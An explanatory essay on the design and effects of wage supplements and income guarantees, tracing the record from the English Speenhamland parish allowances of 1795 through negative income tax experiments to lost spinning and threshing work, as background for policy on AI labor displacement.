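# Wage supplements and income guarantees: the historical record and AI labor displacement

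## How wage supplements and income guarantees work

Wage supplements and income guarantees are public payments that make people's income depend less on having a job. A wage supplement tops up a worker's earnings. Under an income guarantee, the government promises that a person's income will not fall below a set level, whether or not they work. Governments have tried both since 1795, usually because some wages were too low to live on. If AI removes much of the paid work, governments will face a more radical version of this problem. The question is then whether they can separate income from work, and what happened when they tried.

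In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labor would probably make long-term income support necessary for a significant part of the workforce. By November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had long been cautious about a basic income, had conceded that the question deserves serious consideration, according to *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026), a post for a network that campaigns for a basic income.

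### Three designs

What separates the designs is how the payment moves when earnings move.

The best-known modern wage supplement is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) in the United States. It pays nothing to people without earnings and then grows with each dollar earned, up to a maximum. According to Hoynes and Rothstein's *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019), a family with two children in 2017 received 40 cents per dollar earned, up to a little over $5,500 a year, so a parent earning $10,000 got $4,000. The credit then stayed flat until earnings reached roughly $20,000, and fell by about 21 cents for each dollar earned above that. Other supplements fill the gap between a worker's wage and a target, so the worst-paid workers get the most. The English parish allowances from 1795 onward worked roughly this way.

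A negative income tax is an income guarantee that shrinks at a fixed rate as earnings rise. This rate, called the taper, is the share of each extra dollar earned that is subtracted from the payment. Milton Friedman proposed the idea in 1962 to replace the American welfare programs of the time. Most of those programs took away a full dollar of benefit for every dollar earned, according to Moffitt's *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy* (2003). Under figures Friedman later gave, a family of four with no other income would get $3,600 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so the payment would reach zero at earnings of $7,200.

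A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no work requirement and no means test. Hoynes and Rothstein reserve the name for a payment that a person could live on, while some prominent advocates, such as Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, would also count a smaller one. By the stricter definition, no rich country had run a UBI, even as a pilot, when Hoynes and Rothstein wrote in 2019. Most of the evidence about UBI therefore comes from payments that share only some of its features.

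### The payment formula

One line of arithmetic covers every income guarantee in this history:

payment = max(0, G − t × earnings)

G is the guarantee, the amount a person with no earnings gets, and t is the taper. The "max(0, …)" keeps the payment from going below zero. The payment reaches zero when earnings equal G/t, the break-even point.

Suppose the guarantee is 200 a week and a worker earns 150. With a 100% taper, the payment is 50 and total income is 200, the same as if the worker had no job. With a 50% taper, the payment is 125 and total income is 275, and the payment continues until earnings reach 400. A UBI of 200 has no taper, so the worker has 350 before the taxes that fund it.

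| Weekly earnings | Total income, 100% taper | Total income, 50% taper | Total income, UBI before tax | Total income, UBI with a 50% tax on all earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 150 | 200 | 275 | 350 | 275 |
| 300 | 300 | 350 | 500 | 350 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 700 | 450 |

The comparison changes once tax is included. Suppose the government pays for the UBI with a flat 50% tax on all earnings, which covers the cost if average earnings are 400 and stay there. The worker on 150 pays 75 in tax and ends up with 275, the same as under the negative income tax. In Friedman's full version, the two schemes also match above the break-even point, because the taper continues as an ordinary income tax, so someone earning 500 pays 50. Hoynes and Rothstein therefore treat a pure negative income tax and a UBI with a flat tax as the same thing in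 accounting terms.

The sociologists Calnitsky and Latner, in *Basic Income in a Small Town*, point out that a negative income tax pays people after an office has assessed their income, while a UBI pays everybody first and collects some of the money back later. A UBI therefore moves far more money through the treasury. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion, or roughly three-quarters of all federal spending in 2017. Many recipients would return much of their payment in tax, but the government would still have to collect it.

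The EITC does not fit the simple formula, since its payment starts at zero and rises. Hoynes and Rothstein handle this with a longer one, for families who meet the eligibility rules:

payment = min(G + S × earnings, M, max(0, M − t × (earnings − P)))

S is the rate at which the payment grows with earnings, M is the maximum payment, and P is the earnings level at which the taper begins. The EITC has G = 0 and a large S. Setting S and P to zero and M equal to G reduces the formula to the negative income tax.

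### Why a payment changes how much people work

Economists split the effect on labor supply, meaning how much people choose to work, into two parts. The first is the income effect. A person with an extra 200 a week has less need of the next hour's pay and may drop a shift, retire earlier or stay in school. The second is the substitution effect, which comes from the taper. At a wage of 10 an hour, an extra hour of work leaves the worker 5 better off under a 50% taper and no better off under a 100% taper.

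A UBI by itself produces only an income effect, but any tax on earnings that funds it adds a substitution effect. A negative income tax produces both effects, and both tend to reduce work. Under a guarantee with a 100% taper, the substitution effect is at its maximum for anyone earning less than the guarantee, because each extra dollar they earn reduces their benefit by a dollar.

The EITC differs from the other programs in that it pays nothing to a parent without a job. The first dollar such a parent earns brings in $1.40, so the substitution effect encourages work. For a parent who already has a job, the credit is extra income, and above about $20,000 in pay it shrinks with each further dollar earned. Theory therefore predicts that more people will work and that those who were already working will work somewhat shorter hours.

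Hoynes and Rothstein offer a rough calculation of the income effect. A UBI of $12,000 per adult, with no taper, would raise the income of the average single-adult household by about a third. If each 1% of extra income cuts hours worked by 0.05% to 0.10%, as past research suggests, hours would fall by 1.6% to 3.3%. That research mostly concerns smaller sums, though, and people may behave differently once the payment is enough to live on. Studies of lottery winners suggest that the response stays about proportional as the prize grows, but Hoynes and Rothstein call the evidence on this scant.

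Lowering the taper can raise or lower total hours worked, as Moffitt explains. In the earlier example with a guarantee of 200, a 100% taper puts the break-even point at 200, so someone earning 300 gets nothing and is unaffected by the program. Cutting the taper to 50% raises the break-even point to 400. This person now receives 50 and loses half of any additional earnings, and both effects encourage shorter hours. However, some people who had no job under the 100% taper now find it worth taking one.

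Moffitt simulated how many fewer hours a week American single mothers would work under an income guarantee than with no program. If the guarantee is at the official poverty line and mothers respond weakly to financial incentives, they work about four hours less with a 100% taper and about one hour less with a 50% taper. If the guarantee is at half the poverty line and mothers respond strongly, they work a little over two hours less whether the taper is 100%, 50% or 25%. The effect of cutting the taper depends heavily on how many people have incomes just above the old break-even point, which varies by place and group.

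### Who ends up with the money

The explanation so far assumes a fixed wage. In practice, employers may change wages in response to a payment, and landlords and shopkeepers may change rents and prices, so someone other than the recipient may gain. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ends up better or worse off once wages, rents and prices have adjusted.

The taper also determines how the worker and the taxpayer share the loss from a wage cut. In the worked example, suppose an employer cuts the weekly wage from 150 to 100. With a 100% taper, the public payment rises from 50 to 100 and the worker still has 200. The employer saves 50 at the taxpayer's expense, and the worker has no financial reason to object. With a 50% taper, the worker and the taxpayer each lose 25. With a UBI, the worker loses the full 50, and so has the most reason to resist the cut or look for another job.

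Whether an employer can sustain a wage cut depends on the supply of workers and on labor demand, meaning how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. A supplement that people can get only by working tends to bring more of them into the labor market, which pushes wages down. An unconditional payment should raise wages. Hoynes and Rothstein note that if some people work less, wages rise for those who stay in the labor market. Calnitsky and Latner add that people who can get by without a job can turn down a bad one, so employers may have to offer more.

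### Paying scattered households or a whole town

The American experiments with a negative income tax chose low-income households at random to receive payments and left others as a comparison group. *The negative income tax* (1981), an article in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review*, explains that the effect was the difference in work between the two groups. Few methods are better than random assignment at ruling out that the people who got the money were different to begin with.

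The households that received payments in the experiments were a tiny part of the local labor market, so employers had no reason to change their wages. Friends and neighbors kept working, so anyone who cut back did it alone. Because the experiments enrolled only people on low incomes, they also couldn't test whether better-off workers would use a guarantee to reduce their hours.

The alternative is a saturation site, where every resident is eligible. The best example in a rich country is Dauphin, a Manitoba town of just under 9,000 people that took part in the Mincome experiment in the 1970s. People there made their decisions among neighbors facing the same choice. One young married man told the researchers he had joined because "everybody else was". Local employers noticed too, and in February 1975 the chamber of commerce invited Mincome's operations director to answer questions and criticism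 at a meeting.

Calnitsky and Latner also describe how work might move from one person to another in such a place. For example, two people might each work 40 hours a week while a third has no job. With a guaranteed income, the first two cut back to 30 hours each, and an employer gives the remaining 20 to the third. A study that followed only the first two would see their hours fall by a quarter, even though total hours in the town had not changed.

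Mincome also paid scattered households elsewhere in Manitoba, so Calnitsky and Latner could subtract the effect on those households from the effect in Dauphin and treat the remainder as the influence of the community. But nobody assigned people to Dauphin at random, so anything else that happened there in those years can bias the result. A small farming town's labor market is also not much like a big city's.

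### The main cases

The oldest case is from England. Under the Old Poor Law, the parish-run relief system, many parishes topped up labourers' wages from 1795, when Berkshire magistrates adopted the bread-price table known as the Speenhamland scale, until the reform of 1834. The United States ran four large negative income tax experiments, beginning in 1968, according to the encyclopedia article *Negative Income Tax*. Canada ran a similar experiment, Mincome, in Dauphin from 1975 to 1977. Congress never passed a negative income tax, but in 1975 it created the EITC, which leaves out people with no earnings. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, typically $1,000 to $2,000 in the years before Hoynes and Rothstein wrote.

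Recent trials have returned to paying scattered individuals. From 2020 to 2023, the American research organization OpenResearch gave about 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month. Mureithi (2026) cites this trial in the current debate about AI in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*. A German pilot that began in 2021 paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years; more than two million had wanted to take part, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Essay zum Reformpaket der Bundesregierung* (2026).

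## What English parishes paid, 1795 to 1834

In 1795 each English parish, the smallest unit of local government, looked after its own poor under an Act of 1601. Some 15,000 parishes and townships each raised a tax and, within limits, spent it as they chose. *Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) describes how the system worked. Anyone who could not earn enough to live on had a right to relief. The occupiers of land and houses paid for it through the poor rate, and they met as the parish vestry to control the spending. The vestry usually appointed two of its members as overseers of the poor, who collected the rate, decided who qualified and paid out the money.

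The limits came from the magistrates, each of whom had authority over a group of parishes. Applicants turned away by the overseers could appeal to a magistrate, who could order the parish to pay and set the amount. In 1795 the overseer of Ardleigh, in Essex, recorded in the account book that he had given John Lilly five shillings "on complaint by order". So when a bench of magistrates published a table of what a family ought to have, overseers had good reason to follow it.

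Farmers who hired labour dominated most rural vestries. The economic historian George Boyer attributes this partly to an Act of 1782 that weighted votes by the amount of property a person occupied, a principle that Parliament extended in 1818. Shopkeepers, artisans and family farmers who hired nobody also paid the poor rate, so a large farmer who laid off a man for the winter could expect them to share the cost of supporting him.

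### The meeting at the Pelican Inn

England had suffered two bad harvests in a row by the spring of 1795, and war was limiting grain imports. Block and Somers (2003), in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, describe crowds seizing grain from middlemen and bakers while local elites watched the revolution in France. The Victorian Web also attributes the magistrates' decision to fear of riots. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, families around Reading had also lost income from spinning.

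The original plan was to raise wages. On 14 April Charles Dundas, a member of Parliament, told a grand jury at Newbury that labourers needed a living wage, and cited old statutes that let magistrates set one. The county court called a meeting to do so. On 6 May Dundas and seventeen others, seven of them clergymen, met at the Pelican Inn in Speenhamland and voted against fixing wages. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) prints the resolutions. The magistrates "very earnestly" recommended that farmers raise pay in line with prices, and promised to make up family incomes from the poor rate according to a scale. No record of the discussion survives. Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor at the time, reported one argument for the rejected plan, which was that a labourer would have seen a higher wage as a right and not as charity.

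The scale depended on the price of a gallon loaf, which weighed 8 lb 11 oz. (There were 12 pence, written d., in a shilling, written s., and 20 shillings in a pound.) With the loaf at 1s., a man was to have 3s. a week, and his wife and each child 1s. 6d. Each extra penny on the loaf added 3d. for the man and 1d. for everyone else. If p is the price of the loaf in pence and n is the number of dependants, the weekly guarantee in pence was:

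guarantee = 3p + n × (p + 6)

A couple with four children was due 10s. 6d. when the loaf cost 1s. and 13s. 2d. when it cost 1s. 4d., so the guarantee rose by only a quarter when the price of bread rose by a third. Hammond and Hammond read the scale as three loaves for the man and one and a half for each dependant, but that holds only when the loaf cost 1s. At 1s. 4d., the man's share still bought three loaves, while each dependant's bought less than 1.4.

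In January the Oxfordshire magistrates had already set minimum incomes of 6s. for a couple, 7s. with one or two small children, and 1s. for each further child. Berkshire Record Office's *The Speenhamland System 1795* (2011) describes the Berkshire scale as one of many in use. It became famous partly because magistrates elsewhere could easily copy the table.

### A labourer's allowance, worked through

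Clark and Page report that in 1832–33 the parish of Todenham, in Gloucestershire, counted a family's weekly needs as 1s. 3d. for each person, plus 2s. 6d. for the husband and wife together. A couple with four children therefore needed 7s. 6d. plus 2s. 6d., or 10s. a week. The parish paid the difference between that and the man's wage. If he earned 8s. he got 2s., and if he earned 9s. he got 1s. In the general formula, G was 10s. and the taper was 100%.

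The sums were small. Todenham listed eight able-bodied labourers with four or more children, who received an average of 1s. 10d. each, presumably per week, or 14s. 8d. in all. More than four-fifths of the list's £3 19s. total went to widows, infirm old men and children.

Across 337 parishes in 1832–33, the income guaranteed to a couple with three children ranged from 5.6s. to 13.8s. a week. Whether a labourer qualified for a supplement depended on how the guarantee compared with local wages. At Stradbroke in Suffolk, such a family was entitled to 12s. 3d. when a farm worker earned 8s., so nearly every father of three would have qualified. At Ash next Sandwich in Kent, the entitlement was 9s. and the wage 14s. 3d., so hardly any would have. Clark and Page found that in 81 of 261 rural parishes, the guarantee for a family of this size equalled or exceeded the ordinary farm wage outside harvest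 time.

Workers in those 81 parishes may still have gained from extra effort, because some parishes had rules that rewarded it. The best descriptions of these rules are in Nassau Senior's *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, the work of a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws. The parish of Swallowfield, for example, lay partly in Berkshire and partly in Wiltshire, and the two sides used different rules. A couple with six children was due 13s. 6d. at the current price of bread. If the father earned 12s. in a good week, the Berkshire side normally paid the remaining 1s. 6d. The Wiltshire side counted only the ordinary wage of 9s. and paid 4s. 6d. The taper on his earnings above 9s. was therefore zero, but his wife's and children's earnings were still deducted in full.

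Thaxted, in Essex, assumed that every man earned 8s. and let him keep anything above it, "in order that industry may not be discouraged". The vestry at Laughton, in Sussex, did not ask about earnings. Senior thought that perhaps a majority of the parishes that paid allowances tried to count what the applicant had earned. The full taper was therefore common but not universal, and the number of parishes with generous scales overstates how many labourers faced it.

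### Eight kinds of relief under one name

*A Different Kind of Speenhamland* traces the popularity of the word "Speenhamland" to late nineteenth-century historians, who used it as a term of abuse for wage subsidies. Later writers used it even more broadly. Block and Somers list eight things parishes did in these years, and complain that historians often group the first six under one heading and assume they all had the same effects.

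| Modern name | What the parish did |
|---|---|
| Minimum guaranteed income (the bread scale) | Topped up a family's income to a sum that depended on bread prices and family size |
| Seasonal unemployment insurance | Paid farm workers without work a weekly sum in winter |
| Public works | Put unemployed people to work on roads and similar jobs |
| Employer subsidy (the roundsman system) | Reimbursed farmers and others who took on the unemployed |
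| Workfare (the labour rate) | Allotted each employer a share of the unemployed, to hire in place of paying poor rates |
| Child allowance | Added to the income of farm workers with more than two or three young children |
| Workhouse | Made the unemployed live and work in an institution |
| Out-of-parish relief | Helped parishioners in trouble elsewhere, who might otherwise come home and claim |

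The roundsman system took its name from unemployed men who went round the houses of the parish asking for work. At Kibworth-Beauchamp in Leicestershire in 1795, householders gave each man they employed meals and 6d. a day, and the parish added 4d. At Winslow in Buckinghamshire as many as forty people were on the rounds in winter, and the parish paid their whole wage unless a householder chose to employ them. In the version Senior describes, the parish set a man's pay by his family's needs, sold his labour to a farmer for less, and paid the man the difference.

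These differences affected who got the money. Under the bread scale, the parish paid the family, and an employer gained only by cutting wages. A farmer who hired a roundsman got cheap labour immediately, without cutting anyone's pay. Under the labour rate, employers paid wages instead of the tax, so the parish didn't need to pay the worker. Complaints about lazy roundsmen are therefore poor evidence about men in regular jobs whose wages the parish topped up, though critics of the Old Poor Law used them that way.

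### Dear bread, then too little work

The payments also differed by period. Block and Somers identify an early episode of three crises, in 1795, 1802–03 and 1812, when bread prices jumped and parishes helped feed people who had jobs. (Boyer dates the second crisis to 1800–01.) Parishes that used a bread scale behaved much like parishes that did not. Some parishes bought and distributed grain, and in others farmers sold wheat to their workers below the market price. The historian Daniel Baugh examined more than 700 parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex and found that relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat. In these years, at least, generous allowances did not lead to the endless new demands that the Royal Commission later described.

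After 1813 the price of wheat fell, and the problem became a shortage of work. Farmers cut their workforces, especially in winter, when new threshing machines were also replacing hand threshing. Parishes revived the bread scale, but now mainly to set relief for unemployed men until spring. The new scales were less generous than the old ones, even at the same price of wheat. Parishes often spent two or three times as much in winter as in spring or summer.

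Ardleigh had no scale in any of the famine years and adopted one only in September 1823, when many of its people were already on relief. At least 22% of its men aged 15 to 59 drew unemployment pay at some point in 1821, and in 1823 families on regular relief made up 28% of its population.

The typical payment was a wage supplement in 1795 but closer to unemployment benefit in 1825, so findings about one don't automatically apply to the other. Some parishes, including Todenham and Swallowfield, were still topping up the wages of employed men, mostly fathers of large families, in the 1830s.

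### How many people, how much money and where

By Boyer's figures, about a million people, or 11.4% of the population, received relief in 1802–03. Clark and Page put the share at 9% in 1813–15, and at 13% or more in the rural south. Spending on relief peaked at 2.7% of national income in 1818–20. Relief varied greatly by region, as a selection from Boyer's county figures shows.

| County | Share of people relieved, 1802–03 | Spending per head, 1783–85 | Spending per head, 1812 | Spending per head, 1831 |
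|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 22.6% | 11.5s. | 33.1s. | 19.3s. |
| Berkshire | 20.0% | 8.7s. | 27.1s. | 15.8s. |
| Essex | 16.4% | 9.1s. | 24.6s. | 17.2s. |
| Durham | 9.3% | 2.8s. | 9.9s. | 6.8s. |
| Lancashire | 6.7% | 3.5s. | 7.4s. | 4.4s. |
| England and Wales | 11.4% | 4.1s. | 12.8s. | 10.1s. |

The parishes in Clark and Page's sample, most of them very rural, spent an average of £0.8 (16s.) per inhabitant a year on poor relief in 1829–33. That was probably at least a tenth of what a labouring family had to live on. Before the reform, the average was £0.98 in the South East and £0.48 in the North.

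Poverty explains only part of this gap. Clark and Page could explain 14% of the variation between parishes using wages, farming and population density, and 39% once they added region. They suspect that some regions were more willing to give relief than others. Boyer notes that most economic historians have preferred economic explanations, such as seasonal grain farming in the south, but he also cites the historian Steven King, who argues for "very different welfare cultures". If King is right, high spending does not reliably indicate high need.

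It is harder to establish how many parishes used a bread scale, and for how long. Hammond and Hammond wrote that the system "spread like a fever" until only Northumberland and Durham were free of it. They were wrong about Durham at least, because Senior's report describes the parish committee at Darlington paying by a scale in January. One man there earned 9s. and had six children, which entitled him to 13s., so the committee paid him the 4s. difference.

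Later research has mostly contradicted the Hammonds. Block and Somers cite Mark Neuman's study of sixteen parishes in Berkshire, where the scale originated, which found none that used it for the whole period up to 1834. Parishes usually adopted scales when prices were high and let them lapse afterwards. Some scales lasted longer. Malings, in *Operation of the Poor Laws*, reproduces an official's 1834 report on western Oxfordshire, where payment by scale had begun about 24 years earlier and was still "in full operation". But a county's having a famous scale does not show that its parishes used it continuously.

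### The Royal Commission's evidence

Much of what people believed about the Old Poor Law for the next 130 years came from the Royal Commission appointed in 1832. The Commission sent questionnaires to parishes and towns, and sent assistant commissioners to investigate in person. The Peel Web's *The 1832 Commission of Enquiry into the operation of the Poor Laws* reports that 26 investigators visited about 3,000 places. Only about 10% of the questionnaires came back, covering about 20% of the population.

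The commissioners acknowledged the difficulties of their inquiry. According to Senior's account of their proceedings, they changed the rural questions partway through because people had misunderstood some of them. Assistant commissioners were hard to recruit because the work was unpaid, and nobody visited South Wales. The commissioners judged that perhaps half the returns were worthless, but printed them all so that nobody could accuse them of being selective. They also admitted that an index to their early extracts contained opinions, and explained that others had prepared it.

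It is more damaging that the commissioners had an outline of the report ready at the beginning of the 1833 parliamentary session, when most of the evidence was still in manuscript. They themselves said that nobody could make complete use of it in that form. They wrote that they only had to add references to the evidence and any qualifications it might require.

The commissioners argued that the errors of many thousands of witnesses would tend to cancel out, but any bias the witnesses shared would not. Most of them were clergymen, overseers, magistrates and farmers, and Block and Somers note that investigators very rarely questioned anyone who received relief. According to the Peel Web, the questions also confused family allowances with wage subsidies. J. R. McCulloch, an economist of the time, questioned the inquiry's objectivity, and R. H. Tawney later called the report "brilliant, influential,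 and wildly unhistorical".

The Poor Law Report is still the best source on how parishes calculated their payments. Magistrates' clerks had signed the scales it reprints, and an overseer had little reason to invent a rule about counting a man's wages as 8s. The report is much less reliable on how the payments affected people. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined*, Blaug (1964) used a supplement that the reprints had left out and found that only 0.2% of parishes paid anything for a labourer's first two children. The report's anecdotes suggest a far higher number.

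### Four readings

Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, and the commissioners largely adopted its reasoning. He argued that poor people work and put off marriage because they fear hunger. If the parish removes that fear, they become idle and have more children, and poverty grows. On this view, the exact formula for relief hardly matters. Block and Somers point out that Malthus had completed his argument three years after the Speenhamland meeting, too soon for the scale to have caused the effects critics later blamed on it.

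Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels accepted that relief had made labourers poorer but blamed employers. They argued that farmers cut wages because they knew the parish would make up the difference.

Karl Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), agreed that farmers had pushed wages down, and argued that they could do it because the law banned trade unions. He thought that without the ban, the same allowances might have raised wages. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half the manuscript in 1943 and warned that Polanyi was treating Speenhamland as "much more universal than it was", but the manuscript had already gone to the publisher.

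Mark Blaug began the revisionist case in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963). All the authorities had agreed that relief demoralized workers and lowered wages, but Blaug thought they had cause and effect backwards. Low wages and a chronic lack of work in the countryside came first, and parishes used relief to cope. In his 1964 article, Blaug called the system "a welfare state in miniature". Block and Somers, who build on this work, add that the government made the rural slump worse by restoring the pound to its prewar value in gold.

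Malthus, Marx and Blaug disagree about facts. If Malthus was right, labourers should have worked less where relief was generous, and if Marx was right, their wages should have fallen there. For Blaug to be right, jobs must have disappeared before relief spending rose.

### How close it came to a basic income

People who argue about basic income often cite Speenhamland as a precedent. Coppola Comment's *An Experiment with Basic Income* (2019) treats it as an early trial. When the Canadian prime minister floated a guaranteed income in December 2000, a national newspaper brought up the English parishes and the low wages that supposedly followed.

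Boyer describes the bread scale as guaranteeing the head of a household a minimum weekly income "whether employed or unemployed", which makes it an income guarantee, usually with a 100% taper. Many recipients also saw it as an entitlement. A Swallowfield magistrate told the Commission that labourers regarded their "bread money" as much their right as their wages, and quite different from "going on the parish".

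Unlike a UBI, parish relief went to households, usually after the parish had looked into their earnings, and people could normally claim only in the parish where they legally belonged. The Berkshire resolution also covered only the "poor and industrious", who had to satisfy the magistrates that they were doing what they could to support themselves. Block and Somers consider this requirement the crucial difference from modern proposals, most of which would also pay a worker who quit. A labourer who quit in 1795 risked having to justify it to a magistrate. Some parishes later paid able-bodied men without requiring work, but the payments were small. Young men at Alverston, in Warwickshire, got 2s. 6d. or 3s. a week, barely enough to live on.

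Laughton's child allowance was the payment most like a universal one. It began with the third child and paid 1s. a week, rising to 1s. 6d. after six months. A labourer there with a steady 17s. a week, far above the usual farm wage, received it on the same terms as poorer men.

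## Relief in places where machines had removed the work

Malthus and the Royal Commission blamed relief for rural poverty, while Blaug thought the work had disappeared first. Evidence from most parishes can't settle the argument, because low wages, unemployment and high relief occurred together. Useful evidence comes from places where historians know the work disappeared for reasons unrelated to the overseers. The two large cases are spinning machines, which took over women's work from about 1770, and threshing machines, which took over men's winter work, mostly after 1810.

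Places where machines had removed the work are the closest historical match to displacement by AI. Benjamin Schneider and Hillary Vipond argued in *The Past and Future of Work* (2023) that the Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the current changes, because no change since has matched its scale.

### The end of hand spinning

Until the 1770s, women and children all over Britain spun wool, cotton and flax at home for merchants who paid by the piece. The economic historian Joyce Burnette notes that it could take ten spinners to supply one weaver, and that men did not spin. Women fitted the work around the harvest and did most of it in winter, when they often had no other way to earn.

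Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* summarises his 2026 study in the journal *Past & Present*. He estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population, probably more than any other work outside farming. Another historian, Craig Muldrew, had put the figure for England at perhaps 10%. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Machines took over cotton spinning first, and wool and flax later. Workers destroyed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them because they replaced people.

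There were no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that mention whether women could find work. An earlier version, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from them. Three surveys matter most. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Eden's 1797 survey covered fewer places and found only a handful where work was scarce or seasonal. By the 1830s work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered the Poor Law Commission, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Work was seasonal in 19% of parishes, some of which were also in the first group.

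Schneider also traced the places that appear both in Young's books and in the Commission's returns. Around 1770 all of them had some work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. In the 1830s none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work, and in more than a fifth the work was seasonal.

The answers from the 1830s come from the Commission's incomplete survey, and an overseer with a high poor rate to defend had some reason to report that there was no work. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which makes their reports harder to dismiss. Matching the parishes addresses the concern that Young and the Commission heard from different kinds of place, but it can't separate the loss of spinning from the loss of women's farm work, which was also shrinking. The disappearance of spinning is about as certain as anything in this period, but it is unclear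 how much of the lack of work reported in the 1830s it caused.

The new factories replaced few of the lost jobs. In the 1851 census they employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have needed to find something else to do. Some of them certainly found other work, but nobody knows how many. Britain's population had more than doubled since 1770, so comparing percentages overstates the net number of jobs lost.

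*Stranded Spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) reports that factory spinners in the 1790s earned roughly twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, so low pay did not keep hand spinners out of the mills. But the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, and they wanted women and children but few men. A Suffolk ploughman's wife could not take a mill job unless the family gave up his wage. Many mill owners found it easier to take on parish orphans.

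Cheap yarn did create work for hand-loom weavers, who were mostly men in the northern textile districts. Demand for them soared in the 1780s, but power looms later brought them poverty and unemployment too (Allen 2016, *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*).

Many economists and historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. They point out that people had the same fears in the 1960s, when unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise, and that few figures show the Industrial Revolution was different. Schneider's evidence answers only part of this objection, because he can estimate how many people spun before and after the machines but not how many were left without work. Some scholars also think women gave up paid work because they preferred to be at home. The parish returns are evidence against that view,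 since they report a shortage of work rather than of women willing to do it.

English bootmakers fared better than spinners when machines entered their trade. Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of bootmaking based on more than 170 million census records from 1851 to 1911. Machines eliminated 152,000 craft jobs, but 144,000 new ones appeared. Established bootmakers rarely lost their jobs, and the old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. By contrast, spinners' work disappeared within a few decades, and most of the new jobs were elsewhere or went to men. Schneider calls the spinners' case atypical in the number of people affected and in how much more productive the machines were.

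### Did Berkshire pay for lost spinning?

An older account describes the Speenhamland scale as partly a replacement for what families had earned by spinning. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian William Cunningham wrote that the Berkshire magistrates "tried to grant allowances in lieu of the receipts from spinning", and that the allowances "smoothed the way" for spinning machines by relieving distress and preventing agitation.

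Cunningham gives no evidence for the claim about Berkshire. His footnotes on that page support other points, that spinners had sometimes needed relief as early as 1766 and that some women destroyed their wheels once they could count on parish relief. The Pelican Inn resolutions don't support him either, because households that had never owned a spinning wheel qualified on the same terms. The high bread prices and food riots that Block and Somers emphasize fit the resolutions and their timing much better. If Eden was right that women could still find work in most places in 1797, the loss of spinning work was not yet a national emergency.

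The magistrates must have known that families were losing income from spinning. David Davies, a Berkshire clergyman, stressed in 1795 how much labourers' families depended on it. Whatever the magistrates intended, their formula replaced some of the lost income, because it counted the earnings of a man's wife and children as well as his own.

A pamphleteer of about 1794 estimated that a wife and four children could earn 6s. or 7s. a week by spinning (*Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794*, Modern History Sourcebook). If the father earned 8s. and the others earned 6s., the family had 14s. a week. With the loaf at 1s., the Berkshire guarantee for a family of six was 10s. 6d., so they would have received nothing from the parish. If the spinning stopped, they were entitled to 2s. 6d., less than half of what they had lost. With the loaf at 1s. 4d., they were entitled to 5s. 2d., which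 replaced most of the loss. The pamphleteer was campaigning against the machines, and Humphries and Schneider think that commentators of the time exaggerated spinners' earnings. If the family had earned less from spinning, the allowance would have replaced a larger share of the loss.

The same formula may explain the destroyed wheels, because a family already on relief faced a 100% taper on whatever the wheel brought in.

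Cunningham's second claim, that relief eased the machines' arrival, is harder to judge. Eden argued in 1797 that the country should accept labour-saving machines and use relief to soften the harm to individuals. He compared rejecting the machines to the Turks' keeping out the printing press to protect the livelihoods of hack writers. But his recommendation doesn't show why magistrates acted as they did two years earlier. Cunningham himself mentions riots at Bury in Suffolk in 1816 that seem to have been partly about spinning machines, so relief had not prevented unrest there.

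### Threshing machines

Before mechanization, men threshed grain in barns, beating it loose from the harvested crop with flails. This work provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied what happened where farmers bought threshing machines.

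Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added the machines listed in government-sponsored farm surveys. They then compared parishes with and without a recorded machine. They report winter unemployment in 1834 of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Those labels can't be quite right, because average winter unemployment in their summary table is 12.8%, higher than either group's figure. They look more like the rise in unemployment from summer to winter, which averaged 5.5 percentage points. On either reading, parishes with machines had about two points more unemployment in winter, and the machines made no difference in summer.

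That seasonal pattern is some of the best evidence on whether relief or lost work came first. The extra unemployment appears only in the months when the machine did the men's work. If allowances had caused it, it should have appeared in July as well as in January.

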